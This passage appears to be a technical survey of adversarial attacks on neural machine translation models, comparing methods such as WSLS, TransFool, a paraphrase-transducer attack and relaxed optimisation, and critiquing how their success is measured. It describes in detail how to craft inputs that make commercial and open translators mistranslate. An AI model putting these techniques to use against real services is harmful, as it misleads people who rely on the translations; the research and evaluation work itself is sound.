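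The example for Bing is weaker. The altered Chinese warns of outbreaks "such as disease and dysentery" and adds that "these patients may cause thousands of deaths". In Bing's translation, the outbreaks "can cause thousands of deaths". This departs from the source but turns an odd statement into a sensible one. Bing would still score worse on a round trip, because translating its output back into Chinese could not recover the word for "patients". Zhang and colleagues present both examples as evidence of strong readability.

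The candidate words are a likely source of the trouble. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the candidates that attacks on English text classifiers typically use. They took words that one such attack had replaced in news stories and found the 30 nearest neighbours of each in word vectors adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. Another 1.01 were synonyms in another sense, 1.55 were other forms of the same word, and about 27 were none of these. When a masked language model predicted the candidates from context, the average number of synonyms in the required sense fell to 0.08.

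Chiang and Lee counted only the synonyms listed in WordNet, which omits many acceptable replacements. WSLS also used ten neighbours instead of 30 and a different embedding space, so its candidates may have been better. Taking candidates from WordNet would not have solved the problem. PWWS, the classifier attack from which WSLS took the idea of saliency, does this, and only 20.2% of 26,600 replacements it made were synonyms in the right sense.

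When Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran WSLS on English text, probably with different word vectors, it replaced "AIDS" with "CPR mannequins" and "vulnerable" with the misspelling "susceptable".

Replacing a fixed 20% of the words increases the risk. A 25-word sentence would get five substitutions, and even if each independently had an 80% chance of preserving the meaning, all five would do so only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

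## 2022: stricter tests of what counts as success

The WSLS results were open to doubt for two reasons. The back-translator might have caused some of the damage, and the score did not penalize changes to the source sentence's meaning. In 2022, Lai and colleagues addressed the first problem and Merkhofer and colleagues the second. They disagreed about whether an attack may change the source's meaning. Lai and colleagues accept an attack that turns "support" into "oppose", provided the victim model then mistranslates the new sentence, while Merkhofer and colleagues penalize the attacker for every change to the source.

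### A second round trip

Lai and colleagues describe a Chinese sentence in which "light" replaced "huge". The victim model translated the new sentence well, but the back-translator translated that output poorly, so a test based on a single round trip would count the back-translator's mistake as the victim's.

Their solution is a second round trip that starts from the victim's output. As before, f is the victim, g the back-translator and S the BLEU score. The original and altered sentences are x and x′, the victim's translation of x′ is y′, and y_ref is the human translation of x. The two measures are

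d_src = [S(x, g(f(x))) − S(x′, g(f(x′)))] / S(x, g(f(x)))

d_tgt = [S(y_ref, f(g(y_ref))) − S(y′, f(g(y′)))] / S(y_ref, f(g(y_ref)))

The first measure, d_src, is the percentage decrease from the WSLS paper. The second, d_tgt, tests the translation y′. The back-translator translates y′ into the source language, the victim translates the result again, and BLEU compares the victim's two outputs. The human translation goes through the same round trip to show how much loss to expect without an attack. The altered sentence counts as adversarial if d_src is above a threshold β and d_tgt is below a threshold γ.

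If y′ comes back from the second trip nearly unchanged, the back-translator probably translated it correctly, so the loss on the first trip must have come from the victim. The invented cases below use French as the target language and show where this reasoning works. They assume thresholds strict enough for a one-word difference to change the result.

| What goes wrong | Word in the altered sentence | Victim's translation | Back-translation | Translated again | Verdict |
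|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim makes a mistake | lost | gagné (won) | won | gagné (won) | Accepted, correctly |
| The back-translator makes a mistake | lost | perdu (lost) | won | gagné (won) | Rejected, correctly |
| The victim makes two mistakes | lost | gagné (won) | won | perdu (lost) | Rejected, wrongly |
| Nothing, but the back-translator paraphrases | purchase | acheter | buy | acheter | Accepted, wrongly |

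Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a second mistake by the victim model can hide a real success, but they expect this to be rare. Their list of possible causes omits paraphrase, which may be the bigger problem. The second round trip cannot detect it, because "acheter" comes back unchanged.

The thresholds in the experiments were also loose. For Chinese to English, β was 0.01 and γ was 0.5, so a back-translation mistake that lowered the score by 30% on both round trips would still have been counted as the victim model's error. For English to German and English to French, both thresholds were 0.5.

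Even so, the second round trip rejected 23% of the Chinese–English examples that had passed the first test, 12.5% of the English–German ones and 10.5% of the English–French ones. These are rough estimates of how often errors found with a single round trip are attributed to the wrong model. The rate could be higher for WSLS, which tries far more substitutions per sentence.

The extra check takes only two more queries per finished sentence, but it needs a reference translation of the original. It is also applied only at the end, and the method still selects substitutions to maximize d_src.

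### Sentence pairs for training

Zhang and colleagues had produced only altered source sentences, which are no use for ordinary training without matching translations. Lai and colleagues changed both sides of each pair together:

1. An alignment program links each phrase in the source sentence to the phrase that translates it.
2. A masked language model proposes a replacement for each source phrase, and the method makes the replacement that raises d_src most.
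3. A second masked language model, which also takes the altered source sentence as input, fills in the matching phrase in the translation.
4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has replaced 20% of the phrases, then applies the two thresholds.

In one pair, a Chinese sentence about supporting the government's measures became one about opposing them, and the English changed to "we resolutely oppose measures taken by our government". In another, China became Russia in both languages. Earlier attackers had no reference translation for the altered sentence. The new translation serves as a rough one, although a model wrote it and it may contain mistakes.

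Lai and colleagues tested the pairs by adding them to the training data and measuring BLEU. They rebuilt the single round-trip method with the same language models, so that only the filter differed. Unlike WSLS, this version has no local search and considers only one candidate per phrase. The rows for artificial errors average results across five kinds of error, such as deleted or swapped words, at three intensities.

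| Test | Ordinary training | With single round-trip pairs | With double round-trip pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, clean text | 42.72 | 43.06 | 43.48 |
| Chinese–English, artificial errors | 29.6 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| English–German, clean text | 27.94 | 27.42 | 28.37 |
| English–German, artificial errors | 19.7 | 19.0 | 19.9 |
| English–French, real errors | 35.02 | 35.73 | 36.36 |

The German results favour the filter most clearly. Training on pairs from a single round trip produced a worse model than ordinary training, but removing an eighth of those pairs made it slightly better than ordinary training. The removed pairs may have been false successes, or they may just have been the most garbled sentences, which would harm training whichever model had mistranslated them. A comparison with another way of discarding an eighth of the pairs would have helped distinguish these explanations.

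Lai and colleagues also argue that a stricter γ yields examples that do more damage. Without the second trip, the victim's translations of the altered sentences averaged 11.2 BLEU against the machine-made references. With γ set to −10, the average fell to 8.0. But a d_tgt below −10 means that the victim's output scored more than eleven times as high after the second trip as the human translation did. Since BLEU cannot exceed 100, the human translation must have scored below 9.1. The strict setting therefore selects sentences that the two models could barely translate before the attack, so low scores on them are to be expected.

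Xue, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-fused Attack*, later tested the double round-trip method as an attack in its own right. They counted an attack as successful when BLEU against the original reference fell by more than half. On Chinese sentences from WMT 2019, the method succeeded 17.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for their own attack, which swaps characters for others that look similar. They also asked 105 people to read successful examples. On average, readers found 9.8 of the double round-trip sentences easy to understand, the most for any method, but thought only 5.5 had kept the original meaning. Changing a sentence's meaning lowers BLEU against the original reference even when the translation is correct, so 17.3% probably overstates the method's success rate.

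Even with more recent work on round-trip translation, an attacker still has to find out which model caused a failure. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a correlation of 0.946 between model rankings on its main benchmark and on a separate robustness benchmark, and concluded that round trips through frontier models are robust to the classical weaknesses. But these rankings average over many sentences, so they don't show whether a particular sentence failed in the forward or the backward translation.

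Another option is to skip back-translation and compare the source with the translation directly. Oksanen trained a small language model, the same one he had used for back-translation, to do this for machinery manuals. It detected 22% of planted errors before training and 90% after, excluding one type of error. However, most of its alerts on real Finnish translations were false, so an attacker who searched for sentences that triggered alerts might mainly find false ones.

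### A thousand paraphrases

Merkhofer and colleagues, at the American research organisation MITRE, wanted to know whether attacks still worked under realistic conditions. Their attack starts from a database of 2.3 million paraphrases, each with an estimate of how acceptable people would find it. They compiled these into a finite-state transducer, a network that maps an input to possible outputs. At each word or phrase, a path through the network either copies the original or substitutes a listed paraphrase, so each path gives a different version of the sentence. A shortest-path search picks the 1,000 versions with the best paraphrase scores. The search takes under a tenth of a second on one processor and needs no queries to the translation system.

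The victim then translates all 1,000 versions, and the attacker keeps the one with the highest value of

S(x, x′) − S(y*, y′)

where S is now chrF, rescaled so that neither term dominates, and y* is the standard of comparison. In one set of experiments y* was a human reference. In the other it was the victim's own translation of the original sentence, since a real attacker would seldom have a reference. Either way the attack takes about 1,000 queries per sentence, somewhat fewer than WSLS needed in later tests. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker could submit them all at once.

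Merkhofer and colleagues judged the results with Michel and colleagues' success score, which adds the relative loss in translation quality to the similarity between the original and altered source sentences. An attack succeeds if the total is above 1. Merkhofer and colleagues made one change to the score. When the altered sentence gets a better translation than the original, the loss is negative and lowers the total.

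One successful attack inserted a stray "'s" into a sentence about readers criticising The Times. A German system from the Allen Institute then produced a translation that meant roughly "The Times is an American actress." Source similarity was 0.99 and the relative loss 0.89, for a total of 1.88. In another, "Thursday" became "Today (thursday)", and the German translation gave the day as Saturday. The attack can insert or replace whole phrases, so it is not strictly limited to word substitution.

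### Putting chrF on one scale

The success score adds a similarity measured in English to a loss measured in another language. This is fair only if a given change in meaning lowers the similarity score equally in both languages, which is not true of chrF. Merkhofer and colleagues compared a headline about prostate surgery with the opening sentence of the same story in four languages. The chrF score was 0.96 in Czech, 0.89 in English, 0.48 in German and 0.24 in Chinese.

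Chinese scores tend to be low because most words are only one or two characters long. A shared seven-letter English word gives two texts many matching sequences of letters, but a shared Chinese word may give them only one or two matching sequences of characters. An attacker can exploit this difference by choosing edits that lower the English score a little and the Chinese score a lot, without making the translation any worse than the source.

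To compare chrF scores across languages, Merkhofer and colleagues matched them by rank. They took random pairs of text fragments from translated news, cut at corresponding places in every language, and calculated chrF for each pair. For example, the score that a tenth of the Chinese pairs exceed corresponds to the score that a tenth of the English pairs exceed.

Calibration raised the average scores of the study's two English-to-Chinese systems from 27.9 and 26.1 to 42.6 and 41.1 on the English scale. A drop from the higher score to the lower is a loss of 6.5% before calibration and 3.5% after. Much of an attacker's apparent success against Chinese output could come from this difference in scale.

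The study used 1,418 news passages and eight systems that translate from English: four into German, two into Czech and two into Chinese. One of the German systems was Facebook's winning 2019 entry, which WSLS had also attacked. Testing each system's altered sentences on the other seven gave 56 transfer settings. The table shows how many of these settings had an average success score above 1.

| Attack | Tested on | Settings | Uncalibrated, with references | Uncalibrated, without | Calibrated, with references | Calibrated, without |
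|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | The same system | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Paraphrases | Another system | 56 | 31 | 9 | 16 | 2 |
| Seq2Sick | The same system | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seq2Sick | Another system | 56 | 16 | 20 | 3 | 8 |

Paraphrases made with references appeared to transfer in 31 of the 56 settings. Calibration alone lowered this to 16, removing the references alone lowered it to 9, and doing both lowered it to 2. References help the attacker because they show whether a translation has got worse. An attacker without a reference can see only that the translation has changed, and may just reword a part that was already wrong.

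*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation* (2024) found that the usual way of testing targeted attacks also greatly overstated their results, and proposed a new way to test them.

### Seq2Sick without gradients

The Seq2Sick baseline is a black-box version from Morris and colleagues' TextAttack toolkit. It replaces words one at a time with their neighbours in an embedding space, and keeps the replacements that leave the fewest words in common between the output and the text it is compared with. It averaged 285 queries per sentence with a reference and 313 without, about a third as many as the paraphrase attack.

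After calibration, the attack succeeded on only one of the eight systems. The original Seq2Sick had reported far more success, but it had access to the model's gradients, and its test of success ignored changes to the source sentence. Under the MITRE test, a crude substitution loses much of the score for changing the source, whatever its effect on the translation.

Without reference translations, Seq2Sick's sentences still transferred more often than the paraphrases in 8 settings, while the paraphrases transferred more often in 2. Perhaps Seq2Sick's cruder substitutions depended less on features specific to one system.

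Some individual attacks also succeeded where the average did not. When the attacker had no references, 35% of transferred paraphrases scored above 1 on the new system, although the average score was above 1 in only 2 of 56 settings. Someone who wanted a single embarrassing mistranslation, and could try many sentences, would do better than the averages indicate.

### Attacking seven systems to reach an eighth

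The most reliable way to attack an unseen system was to choose paraphrases using the other seven. The attacker averages each paraphrase's effect on those seven systems and picks the one with the best average, without querying the eighth. After calibration, this succeeded against seven of the eight systems with references and four of the eight without, or 11 of 16 settings.

With references, the average success score was only 1.00 to 1.01 on every system. For 66% of the sentences, the method found no paraphrase worth using and kept the original, which scores exactly 1. Only 16% scored above 1. Without references, the best average was 1.02. The results improved as the number of systems grew, and Merkhofer and colleagues expect that adding more would help further.

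### Weak transfer and strong transfer

Merkhofer and colleagues conclude that attacks made on one system seldom transfer to others. A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had reported high transferability, with WSLS sentences losing about 60% of their round-trip score on Baidu and Bing. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because every set of altered sentences in the MITRE study made every system's translations worse, though usually by too little to outweigh the change to the source.

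The adversarial sentences generated by attacking Facebook's system without reference translations are typical. Their average similarity to the originals was 0.926, so a translation had to lose more than 7.4% of its score for the attack to succeed. Translations from Facebook's system lost about 14%, while those from the other German systems lost 6% to 7%, the Czech ones 5% to 6% and the Chinese ones 3% to 4%. Roughly half the damage carried over to another German system, but under the MITRE test this was still a failure, or at best a tie.

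| | WSLS on Baidu and Bing | MITRE paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the source | 20% of words | Average similarity of about 0.93 without references |
| Score | BLEU | Calibrated chrF |
| What the score compares | The altered sentence and its round trip | The new translation and a human reference |
| Charge for changing the source | None | Subtracted in full |
| Reported result | Average fall in score | Whether the fall exceeds the charge |

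The missing penalty for altering the source sentences cannot explain the whole difference. With a 60% loss, WSLS would pass the MITRE test if its altered sentences kept a similarity above 0.4 to the originals, which they probably did. The more important question is whether the 60% measures damage to the translation at all. BLEU is sensitive to scattered mismatches, and the back-translator was trained on the original sentences, so the score could have fallen a long way even if the service translated every altered sentence correctly.

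The MITRE test has the opposite weakness. It still relies on the original sentence's reference, so it can penalise a correct translation. The paraphrases make this less likely, and the penalty for changing the source partly offsets it. Neither group ran the other's attack, so the size of each effect is unknown. Merkhofer and colleagues' estimate is more useful for an attacker who has to preserve the source meaning.

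### Choosing words by attention

Meanwhile, a third group found a way to choose which words to change that needed hardly any queries. In *Attacking neural machine translations via hybrid attention learning*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2022), mainly at the University of Technology Sydney, used attention, the mechanism by which a network weighs the words of a sentence against one another. They reasoned that if a translation depends heavily on a few source words, changing those words should do the most damage.

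The attacker cannot see the victim's attention weights, so the method takes them from two models of its own. One is a small recurrent network that the researchers trained to translate English into Chinese. For each output word j it gives every source word i a weight aᵢⱼ, and the weights for one output word add up to 1. The other is BERT, a masked language model, which supplies similar weights bᵢⱼ between the words of the English sentence. The importance of source word i is

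Hᵢ = (1 − λ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ + λ Σⱼ bᵢⱼ

The first sum is high when many words of the translation draw on word i, and the second is high when many of word i's neighbours draw on it. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums.

The attack hides the one to five most important words and uses another masked language model, RoBERTa, to suggest replacements. It then uses a sentence encoder, which turns whole sentences into vectors, to pick the version closest in meaning to the original. Unlike WSLS, the method never checks which substitution harms the translation, so it relies on having found the right positions.

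None of these steps queries the victim. Ni and colleagues queried it beforehand to tune λ, trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on 1,000 sentences with references. That could take up to 101,000 queries per victim, or about eight for each of the roughly 13,000 test sentences. The best values were 0.68 for Google, 0.47 for Baidu and 0.41 for an open model from Helsinki. Ni and colleagues say that the translation weights mattered more for Google, but in their formula a λ of 0.68 gives more weight to BERT. An attacker could skip the tuning and set λ to 0.5, though the attack might be weaker.

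On one WMT 2020 test set, averaged over one to five replaced words, the attack lowered BLEU by 47% to 55% across the three translation systems, but lowered the sentence encoder's score by only 20% to 26%. Michel and colleagues' success score adds source similarity to the proportional drop in translation score, and an attack succeeds if the total exceeds 1. With BLEU, source similarity was about 0.36 to 0.38 and the totals are 0.84 to 0.93, so the attack fails on all three systems. With the encoder, source similarity was 0.83 to 0.84 and the totals are 1.03 to 1.09, so it succeeds on all three. The encoder totals are close enough to 1 that a mismatch between its English and Chinese scales could change the result.

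Ni and colleagues compared the method with Morpheus, Seq2Sick, two attacks adapted from text classifiers, and a version of their own attack that chose positions at random. The random version is the most informative baseline because it uses the same replacement procedure, and choosing positions by attention did more damage. They did not test or cite WSLS, which uses more than a thousand queries for GOGR before local search begins. A comparison would have shown how many of those queries a ranking by attention could replace.

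## 2023: attacks guided by a surrogate model

WSLS uses most of its queries to find out which substitutions damage the translation. An attacker with a local translation model can instead estimate this from that model's gradients, hoping that the victim model has similar weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues did this in 2020 with copies of commercial systems, but needed millions of queries to make them. In 2023, Sadrizadeh and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL and the defence agency armasuisse, introduced TransFool, an attack that uses a surrogate anyone can download.

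### TransFool's three terms

In its white-box form, TransFool searches for the altered sentence x′ that minimises

L = L_adv + α L_sim + β L_flu

where α and β are constants that set the weight of the second and third terms.

- The adversarial loss L_adv is the average log-probability that the translation model gives to each token of the reference translation. Lowering it makes the correct translation less likely.
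- The similarity loss L_sim is the average of 1 − cos(vᵢ, v′ᵢ) over all positions, where vᵢ and v′ᵢ are the vectors of the original and new tokens. A token that stays the same adds nothing.
- The fluency loss L_flu is the average of −log Q(x′ᵢ | x′₁, …, x′ᵢ₋₁), where Q is the probability that a language model gives to a token after reading the ones before it. It rises when the sentence becomes odd.

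The vectors in L_sim come from the language model, not the translation model. A linear layer converts the translation model's embeddings into the language model's, so one gradient covers all three terms.

Suppose the attack replaces one word in a 20-token sentence with a word whose cosine similarity to the original is 0.6. L_sim is then 0.4/20 = 0.02. Three such replacements would raise it to 0.06, so the search would need a larger drop in L_adv to offset them. But L_adv has no lower limit, since a log-probability can fall indefinitely, while L_sim can never exceed 2. Without the stopping rule, the search could keep making the reference less probable long after it had ruined the translation, so the rule helps keep the changes small.

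### From a gradient to a real sentence

TransFool has to turn the gradient into tokens that someone could type. It works as follows:

1. Start from the embedding vectors of the original sentence.
2. Move all the vectors a small step in the direction that lowers L.
3. At each position, find the real token whose language-model vector has the highest cosine with the moved vector. This is the projection step.
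4. If these tokens form a sentence that the attack has not tried before, continue from that sentence's vectors. Otherwise, continue from the moved vectors.
5. Translate each new sentence and calculate its BLEU score against the reference. Stop when the score has fallen to a set fraction of the original score, or when the attack reaches its limit on steps.

The fourth step lets small movements add up. One gradient step is usually too short to bring a vector closer to a different word than to the original, so if the attack returned to real tokens after every step, it could stay on the original sentence forever.

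In the black-box form, the attacker uses the gradients of Marian NMT, a family of open models that each translate between one pair of languages. The victim, mBART50, is a larger multilingual model. It translates each new sentence in the last step, and the attacker uses the translation only to decide whether to stop.

The victim's outputs therefore never influence which sentence TransFool tries next. For a given original, it would generate the same series of sentences whichever system it was attacking, so the attacker could prepare them all before making a query. The attack is in effect a series of transfer attempts that ends with the first success. In WSLS, by contrast, the victim's outputs determine every substitution.

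### The comparison with WSLS

Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran both attacks on mBART50, which translated from English into three languages. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the BLEU score against the reference by more than half. The query counts are averages per sentence.

| Target language | Success, TransFool | Success, WSLS | Queries, TransFool | Queries, WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
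| French | 70.19% | 56.21% | 27 | 1,423 |
| German | 66.76% | 44.33% | 23 | 1,262 |
| Chinese | 63.27% | 40.00% | 36 | 1,782 |

TransFool's success rate was 14 to 23 percentage points higher than WSLS's, and it used about a fiftieth of the queries. For French, TransFool took 43 seconds per sentence and WSLS took 1,905.

WSLS used about as many queries as its search rules would predict, but some were unnecessary for this task because WSLS keeps searching after a translation is bad enough. Stopping at half the original BLEU score would have saved many queries, but it couldn't have closed the gap in query counts, since the greedy start needs 200 queries before its first substitution in a 20-word sentence. ROGR, which picks its positions at random and needs far fewer queries, would have been a more informative comparison on query counts.

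### Whether the test favoured TransFool

The definition of success favours TransFool, which uses BLEU against the reference to decide when to stop. WSLS instead maximises the loss in round-trip BLEU, and a substitution that does well on one measure may have little effect on the other. Zhang and colleagues gave WSLS a similar advantage in 2021 by scoring it with its own objective.

The two attacks were much closer in average damage than in success rate. In French, both lowered BLEU by the same proportion on average, and in Chinese WSLS lowered it slightly more. This is possible because TransFool stops soon after it passes the threshold. Suppose one attack lowers the scores of seven out of ten sentences by 60% and the other three by 40%, while a second attack lowers five by 80% and five by 28%. Both lower scores by 54% on average, but the first succeeds on 70% of sentences and the second on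 only 50%. Someone who wants a few very bad translations might prefer the second attack.

TransFool also needs a human translation of every sentence it attacks, both for L_adv and for the stopping check. Researchers have these for standard test sets, but someone attacking an online service with their own text usually doesn't. They could instead use the victim model's translation of the original sentence, which would take one query. The results would probably be worse, as they were when Merkhofer and colleagues removed the references from their paraphrase attack.

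TransFool needs a surrogate and a language model, while WSLS needs a back-translator and a masked language model. Marian and mBART50 are both public Transformers and were probably trained on some of the same text, so Marian may be a better guide to mBART50's weaknesses than to those of a commercial system.

In an appendix, Sadrizadeh and colleagues replaced WSLS's back-translator with another model, and its success rate in German rose from 44.33% to 51.68%, still 15 points behind TransFool. The result also bears on the earlier worry that WSLS partly exploits the back-translator's mistakes. The success rate here depends only on the victim's output and the reference, so back-translation mistakes cannot raise it directly. But they can lead the search to choose substitutions that barely worsen the victim's translation. WSLS's improvement would make sense if the second model made fewer such mistakes.

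Another appendix reports results on Google Translate for TransFool but not for WSLS, so the two attacks are compared directly on only one victim model. At the rates measured on mBART50, attacking 1,000 sentences with WSLS would take well over a million queries. TransFool became a common baseline for attacks on commercial translators, for example in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025).

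### "Oregon" and "Quebec"

One of the paper's white-box examples is an English news sentence that describes Oregon as "the most eager" and says it is enlisting 5,000 drivers in the country's biggest experiment. TransFool changed only one word, replacing "Oregon" with "Quebec". The French translation of the changed sentence left out the description "the most eager".

Michel and colleagues require substitutions to preserve the meaning, and this one does not. It changes the place to Quebec and also changes which country "the country" refers to, so the correct French translation must change too.

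Sadrizadeh and colleagues reply that a good translator should handle such a change, so that only the name differs in the new translation, as with the patient's name in their medical example. The reply is convincing in this case, because nothing about Quebec justifies leaving out half of the claim.

But the reply does not justify the success rate, because BLEU does not distinguish a lost phrase from a changed name. In the following invented example, the target language is English and the system makes no mistakes.

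| | Text | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Soon the government of Oregon will ask drivers for assistance | – |
| Translation of the original | Shortly the government of Oregon will ask drivers to help | 63.9 |
| Translation after the name changes | Shortly the government of Quebec will ask drivers to help | 26.3 |

The name falls in the middle of a run of seven matching words, so changing it removes every four-word match. Even with a common correction for zero counts, BLEU falls by 59%, and the attack counts as a success. Most name changes would lower BLEU less, but an attack that tries many sentences will tend to find the changes that lower it most.

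A round-trip check avoids this problem, since a correctly translated "Quebec" should come back as "Quebec". Sadrizadeh and colleagues translated the outputs back into English and measured how similar each sentence was to its round trip. The average similarity was 0.81 for the original sentences and 0.73 for the adversarial ones. The attacks therefore did some real damage, unless the back-translator caused the whole difference. A fall of about a tenth is modest for an attack meant to halve BLEU, but the two scales are not equivalent, so these figures do not show how much of the BLEU loss came from legitimate changes.

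Similarity scores are also weak evidence that a source sentence has kept its meaning. TransFool's altered sentences had a sentence-encoder similarity of about 0.85 to the originals. Chiang and Lee found that such encoders gave similar scores whether a word was replaced with a synonym or an antonym. Attackers of text classifiers often set the minimum similarity at around 0.85 or lower, and Chiang and Lee doubt that this filters out invalid substitutions. They attribute the problem to most encoders not being trained to distinguish sentences that share nearly all their words.

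Human evaluation is more reliable here, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues report that TransFool's sentences did better than those of earlier attacks on meaning and fluency. The evaluation covered only white-box attacks and did not include WSLS. It supports the claim that TransFool improved on kNN and Seq2Sick, whose sentences were often garbled, but it doesn't show whether TransFool or WSLS preserves more meaning.

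### A surrogate for a different language

Sadrizadeh and colleagues also tested surrogates that translate into a different language from the victim. For example, an attacker might calculate gradients on an English-to-German model to attack an English-to-French model. The altered English sentences still damaged the victim's translations.

This suggests that part of the weakness lies in how the models process the English sentence, before they generate the translation. Merkhofer and colleagues' results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, since some of the damage their paraphrases did to a German system carried over to Czech and Chinese ones.

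This gives an attacker more surrogates to choose from, since there are more open models for German or French than for less common languages. The attacker still needs translations to compare against, one in the surrogate's target language to compute the surrogate's loss and one in the victim's target language for the stopping check.

### Optimising probabilities instead of one sentence

The second surrogate-guided attack of 2023 came from largely the same researchers as TransFool. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* finds a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary for every position in the sentence. The attacker can then draw as many altered sentences as they like from these distributions. TransFool works on a single sentence at a time, and its path depends on the result of each projection.

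The attack keeps a list of scores Pᵢ for each position i, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities πᵢ. At the start, the original token has a positive score and all the others have zero, so the original is the most likely draw. The attack aims to adjust the scores so that a typical draw damages the translation but keeps the source sentence's meaning.

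Drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice, which normally blocks the gradient. The attack avoids this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the draw with a soft one:

zᵢ = softmax((Pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ)

Here gᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a positive constant called the temperature. The weights zᵢ add up to 1. When the temperature is low, nearly all the weight falls on one token, chosen at random according to the probabilities πᵢ. If the weights were 0.95 for "group" and 0.05 for "team", the model would receive 0.95 times the vector of "group" plus 0.05 times the vector of "team". No word has this vector, but the model can process it, and the gradient shows how to change the scores.

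The loss has two terms, L_adv + α L_sim, and no separate fluency term. But the similarity term now uses vectors that depend on the whole context, so a word that fits the sentence badly can also lower the similarity of its neighbours. It also gives rare tokens more weight than common ones, because changing them usually changes the meaning more.

The attack adjusts the scores 100 times, averaging over five soft draws each time. It then draws 100 real sentences, translates them, and keeps the one with the lowest BLEU score. A lower α damages the translation more but leaves the altered sentence less similar to the original. With the setting used for Marian, more than 90% of the altered sentences reduced the BLEU score by over 30%.

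In the published white-box example, the attack changed "working group" to "working Players" in a sentence about the Migration and Integration working group. Marian's German translation left most of the name in English, as "Migration and Integration Working Players". The paper calls the altered sentence fluent and similar to the original. It is more readable than Seq2Sick's version, in which the group was to "continue its fossil", but "working Players" is not natural English.

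### One hundred tries

For the black-box version, the attacker optimises the distributions on Marian and submits the 100 draws to mBART50. No draw depends on an earlier answer, so all 100 can be sent at once. The table shows the results, with the losses in BLEU and chrF as a share of the original score. The kNN and Seq2Sick sentences were also made on Marian and transferred to mBART50.

| Target language | Attack | Success | BLEU loss | chrF loss | Similarity | Token error rate | Queries |
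|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | kNN | 34.44% | 33% | 15% | 0.82 | 22.66% | – |
| French | Seq2Sick | 25.90% | 20% | 15% | 0.74 | 21.74% | – |
| French | WSLS | 55.92% | 58% | 27% | 0.84 | 31.12% | 1,423 |
| French | Relaxed optimisation | 66.27% | 59% | 23% | 0.85 | 14.73% | 100 |
| German | kNN | 37.47% | 38% | 16% | 0.81 | 22.67% | – |
| German | Seq2Sick | 33.23% | 29% | 20% | 0.66 | 27.19% | – |
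| German | WSLS | 47.28% | 52% | 20% | 0.86 | 29.09% | 1,262 |
| German | Relaxed optimisation | 62.12% | 65% | 20% | 0.85 | 13.22% | 100 |

Apart from using fewer queries, the relaxed attack's clearest advantage over WSLS is its lower token error rate, a measure of how much of the original sentence has changed. Its rate was less than half that of WSLS, and it did similar damage. WSLS replaces 20% of the words, but its token error rate is well above 20%, probably because the rate is based on pieces of words and an unusual replacement may split into several.

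Optimisation took 2.9 seconds, and generating and testing the 100 draws took another 16.6 seconds. The relaxed attack is about twice as fast as TransFool but uses almost four times as many queries in French. An attacker would prefer TransFool when paying for each query, but might prefer the relaxed attack if access is free.

WSLS has the same query counts and running time as in the TransFool paper, but its success rate is 55.92% instead of 56.21% in French and 47.28% instead of 44.33% in German. The identical counts suggest that both papers used the same runs and scored them differently. Differences of two or three points between attacks therefore mean little, but the relaxed attack leads WSLS by 10 points in French and 15 in German.

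The lead over kNN and Seq2Sick is harder to interpret, because those attacks submitted one finished sentence and the relaxed attack had 100 tries. If each draw independently had a 1% chance of halving the BLEU score, at least one of 100 would succeed 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The real draws are not independent, since they all come from the same distributions, so the chance per draw must vary a lot between sentences. A test with one draw, or with 100 variants of each kNN sentence, would have shown how much the optimisation contributed.

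Having many chances may also explain why losing the victim's gradients made so little difference to the success rate. With gradients from mBART50 itself, the attack succeeded on 65.16% of French sentences and 66.46% of German ones, compared with 66.27% and 62.12% without them. But the black-box attack made up for its less accurate gradients partly by changing more of the sentence. In French, its token error rate was 14.73%, against 8.92% for the white-box attack.

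### When chrF replaces BLEU

The relaxed attack keeps the draw with the lowest BLEU score, so BLEU is likely to overstate its effect. chrF matches human ratings better, and by that measure WSLS did more damage in French (27% against 23%) and the two attacks tied in German.

The averages from the table also give a rough version of Michel and colleagues' success score, where a total above 1 is a success. With the encoder's similarity and the loss in chrF, the totals are:

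| Attack | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Seq2Sick | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| WSLS | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Relaxed optimisation | 1.08 | 1.05 |

WSLS scores slightly higher with chrF, but with BLEU the relaxed attack leads by 1.44 to 1.42 in French and by 1.50 to 1.38 in German. The exact totals mean little because they combine similarity and translation scores that are on different scales, but which attack ranks higher depends on the measure. The evidence that surrogates make attacks much more efficient is therefore far stronger than the evidence that they make them more damaging.

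### Gradients without a reference translation

Attacks that optimise in a continuous space also give limited control over individual substitutions, as Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*. Every position can move at once, and the attacker learns only afterwards which tokens have changed. Tokens may also be fragments of words, so the result may contain misspelled words.

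Kalikman and colleagues use gradients to shortlist single-token swaps, then test the swaps and keep the several best sentences at each step. One version limits replacements to about 10,000 whole English words. The gradients come from Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. The search therefore doesn't need a reference translation, a surrogate translator or queries to the system under attack.

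They tested the method on 200 English texts, which three models translated into five languages. A second version, which allows word fragments and then repairs the fluency, lowered an automatic estimate of translation quality from 0.93 to 0.82, while ordinary paraphrasing lowered it to 0.88. The goal was to build harder test sets, so the altered text did not have to keep the original meaning. For example, a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." An attacker who wanted to keep the meaning would have to add a similarity term like the one in TransFool, which would leave far fewer sentences to choose from.

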